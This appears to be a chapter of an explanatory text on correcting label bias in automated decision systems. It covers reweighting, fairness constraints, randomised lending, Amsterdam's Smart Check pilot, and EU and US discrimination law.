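A system that maximises agreement with this file will turn a modest clerical bias into the rejection of every woman, because even women with strong applications are recorded as late slightly more often than not. It will still accept men with strong applications.

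If the lender believes that men and women repay equally often, it can multiply the weight of each woman's on-time record by 7/3. The 30 on-time records then count as 70, equal to the 70 late records, which matches the even split among the men. Among women with strong applications, the weighted count is 56 on time to 26 late, so the system accepts them. Among women with weak applications, it is 14 to 44, so the system still rejects them.

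If the file had been accurate, the same weights would have led the lender to accept the 50 women with strong applications, 26 of whom would actually have paid late.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, justify reweighting for a broader class of biases. They assume that a set of true, unbiased labels exists and satisfies a chosen standard of fairness, such as equal rates of positive labels. They also assume that the people who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate, so those labels are as close to the true ones as their overall bias allows. Under these assumptions, training on suitably weighted biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, although the weighting can slightly change how often different kinds of people appear in the data.

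Their method finds the weights by trial and error:

1. Train a system on the file as it is and measure the gap between the groups.
2. If the system accepts too few members of one group, raise the weight of that group's positive examples and lower the weight of its negative ones.
3. Train the system again with the new weights, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

Some other methods change the recorded labels. Jiang and Nachum warn that this may be illegal, because a court could regard it as training on false data. Reweighting avoids that problem because it leaves the labels unchanged.

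One test of reweighting training examples used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20% of the training examples chosen at random and labelled as 2s. A classifier trained on the damaged labels classified 88.18% of the test digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% achieved with the true labels. The method required a fact missing from the damaged data, that 2s should make up about 10% of the digits. This is easy to check for handwriting, but for loans the corresponding fact is each group's true repayment rate, which people disagree about.

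Results on real data are harder to interpret. In predicting which American communities had high crime rates, reweighting reduced a measure of the difference in positive predictions between racial groups from 0.42 to 0.01, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. The researchers could measure errors only against the recorded labels. The correction made the predictions much worse if those labels were accurate, but if they were biased, some of the new "errors" may have been improvements.

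### Requiring equal treatment in training

A *fairness constraint* requires training to find the most accurate rule among those that treat groups equally in some specified way. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, show that such a constraint can increase accuracy when the training labels are wrong, although developers usually expect it to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Their most successful constraint is *equal opportunity*. Among people with a positive label, the system must accept the same share of each group. In the lender's file, the right rule is to accept everyone with a strong application and nobody else. It satisfies the constraint:

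- men recorded as on time: 120 of 150 accepted, or 80%;
- women recorded as on time: 24 of 30 accepted, or 80%.

The clerks' errors do not affect this equality because they removed the same share of on-time records from women with strong applications as from women with weak ones. A system that rejects every woman accepts 0% of the women recorded as on time, so the constraint would force it to reject every man recorded as on time too.

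| Rule | Disagreements with the file | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept men with strong applications, no women | 90 | 110 |
| Accept everyone with a strong application | 92 | 80 |
| Accept nobody | 180 | 200 |

Without the constraint, training picks the first rule because it matches the file slightly more often than the right rule does. The constraint excludes the first rule, and the right rule fits the file far better than a rule that accepts nobody.

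*Equalized odds*, a stricter constraint, would exclude the right rule here because it also requires the system to accept the same share of each group among people with a negative label. The right rule accepts 20% of the men recorded as late (30 of 150) but 37% of the women recorded as late (26 of 70), because many of those women actually paid on time.

Requiring equal acceptance rates would allow the right rule in this example, but can exclude it when records are missing. Suppose the application predicts repayment perfectly and half of all women repay, but half of the women who repaid are missing from the file. Only a third of the women left in the file repaid. If half of the men in the file repaid, the right rule would accept a third of the women and half of the men. The requirement would therefore push the lender to accept women who will not repay, reject men who will, or both.

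Reweighting can fail when some records are wrong and others are missing. In an example from Blum and Stangl, applied here to 96 women, 24 repay. Clerks mark 12 of these 24 as late, and 48 of the 72 women who don't repay are missing from the file. The file then lists 12 women as on time and 36 as late. The recorded repayment rate is 25%, the same as the true rate, so the usual comparison of rates shows nothing to correct. But half of the women who repaid are recorded as late, and any further bias would lead the system to reject all the women who repaid. The equal opportunity constraint still yields the right rule in this case.

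In the general result, the constraint works with any amount of missing or mislabelled data short of total loss, provided that the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best possible rule is wrong less than a third of the time. The proof assumes that data are unlimited, that the groups are equally likely to qualify, that the best rule is equally accurate for both, and that the record's errors occur at random among qualified people in the disadvantaged group. If clerks were harsher on women with strong applications than on those with weak ones, the two shares of 80% would no longer match.

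A constraint can have odd effects when the groups have different rates of positive outcomes. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined corrections for a student early warning system controlled by an outside vendor. One correction brought the true positive rates (the share of people with a positive label who got a positive prediction) for women and men to within five percentage points of each other by giving almost everyone a positive prediction. The true positive rate rose to over 99% for both groups, but the *false positive rate* (the share of people with a negative label who got a positive prediction) rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

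Another correction in the study treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. That group was international students, who already received positive predictions more often than domestic students. Someone who knows the institution has to decide which group needs protection, because group size doesn't determine this.

### Accepting some cases at random

Reweighting the data or constraining the model cannot show what would have happened to people an institution turned away. The direct way to find out is to accept some of them by lottery.

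In the earlier example of applicants with thin files, loan officers approved 20 of 100, and the lender did not know that half of the other 80 would have repaid. If the lender gives each refused applicant a 10% chance of a loan, it will make about eight extra loans, of which about four will be repaid. Each of these borrowers represents ten refused applicants, so the lender can estimate that 40 of the 80 would have repaid. Adding the 18 known repayments gives the correct overall repayment rate of 58%.

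A lottery works even if nobody knows why the officers refused people, because chance alone decides which refused applicants get a loan. It also breaks the feedback loop in which a lender never learns that northerners repay, since a few northerners will always receive loans.

Eight loans are too few for a reliable estimate. If four of the eight borrowers repay, the true repayment rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. With 400 random loans, the uncertainty falls to about five percentage points either way, but about 200 of the borrowers will default. The lender loses money, and the borrowers may end up with debts and damaged credit records they would have avoided if refused.

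Lenders can limit the harm by making the random loans small, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. They can also choose recipients only from applicants just below the cut-off, who are less likely to default than the other refused applicants. Lenders then learn whether to move the cut-off slightly, but not whether the system is badly wrong about people far below it.

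In other settings, the potential harm rules out a lottery. A hospital cannot send randomly chosen asthma patients home with pneumonia to see how many die. A court that released randomly chosen defendants would put other people at risk without giving them a say. When the decision is whom to investigate, the harm comes from intervening rather than holding back, because a lottery would expose some people to an intrusive inquiry although nothing about them looks suspicious.

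### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system, called Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The city trained the model on its own past welfare investigations and left out nationality and gender. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and it tested the results for bias before using them.

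Those tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, which largely removed this difference in testing. But in a pilot on real applications, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city ended the project.

The reweighting had equalised results on the past investigations, but new applicants might not resemble the people in those files. The files also have selective labels, because they contain nothing about applicants whom nobody suspected. Investigating a random sample of applicants would have given the city better training data, but it would also have subjected many honest people to an investigation.

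The pilot compared the model's flags with what caseworkers found among new applicants, which tests on old data could not do. Without the pilot, the city would have had good reason to believe that the correction had worked.

### Is bias easier to prove in a model than in a panel?

Amsterdam was able to measure the bias in Smart Check, change the model and measure again. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that this is a general advantage of algorithms over human decision-makers. People who discriminate may hide their reasons or be unaware of them, and nobody can rerun a job interview with a candidate of a different race. An algorithm's developers have to choose a label, features and training examples. If they keep these, an investigator can examine each choice and put the same application through the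 system with one detail changed.

Correcting the program in William Evans's test at St George's Hospital Medical School would have required editing only a few numbers. To change how a panel decides, a school has to alter the habits of several people, and it may never know whether it succeeded.

The argument assumes that somebody has access to the system, and Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein accept that the law would have to secure that access. Evans worked at the school and could examine the program, whereas a rejected applicant would have seen only a letter. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that such systems are often opaque, which makes it hard for people to tell whether one has discriminated against them. Even the organisation using a system may be unable to change it. The corrections in *Fairness Theatre* had to work from outside the vendor's model. One of them used a substitute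 model to decide which predictions to alter, and it altered none for gender.

Access is not always enough, either. An investigator can easily establish that a system scores men higher than women, but whether those scores are biased depends on whether the labels were accurate. Like the lender, the investigator then has to explain a gap that has several possible causes.

The effects of a biased model also depend on how the people making the final decision use its recommendations. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation, and warns that officials may follow a recommendation to avoid responsibility. Testing the model alone would miss cases where officials accept its advice about one group and overrule it about another.

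### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and welfare. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. As adopted, the article also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Most of the corrections described above require such data, because a developer cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

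Under the original Act, these duties were to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so providers need to check the current text for the start date.

Ceccon and colleagues criticise the rules for not defining how a provider should look for bias or how much effort is enough. They propose a first version of a *Data Bias Profile*, which a provider could publish with a dataset to report measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies. Unlike a simple count of each group in the data, the profile could reveal biased labels.

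United States law has no general equivalent of Article 10. Employers are instead accountable for the results of their decisions under older discrimination law, which covers deliberate unequal treatment and *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A common rule of thumb compares selection rates. If a system selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) guideline and counts as evidence of disparate impact. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

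In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statutes, and private individuals can still sue under them.

One such lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns who is responsible when an employer uses another company's software. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 it allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, but neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated.

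Discrimination law also has a gap that fairer training data cannot close. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that most statutes protect only listed characteristics, such as race and sex. A system may sort people into new categories that correlate with none of these, and someone it repeatedly rejects on that basis may have no legal claim, however arbitrary the category.
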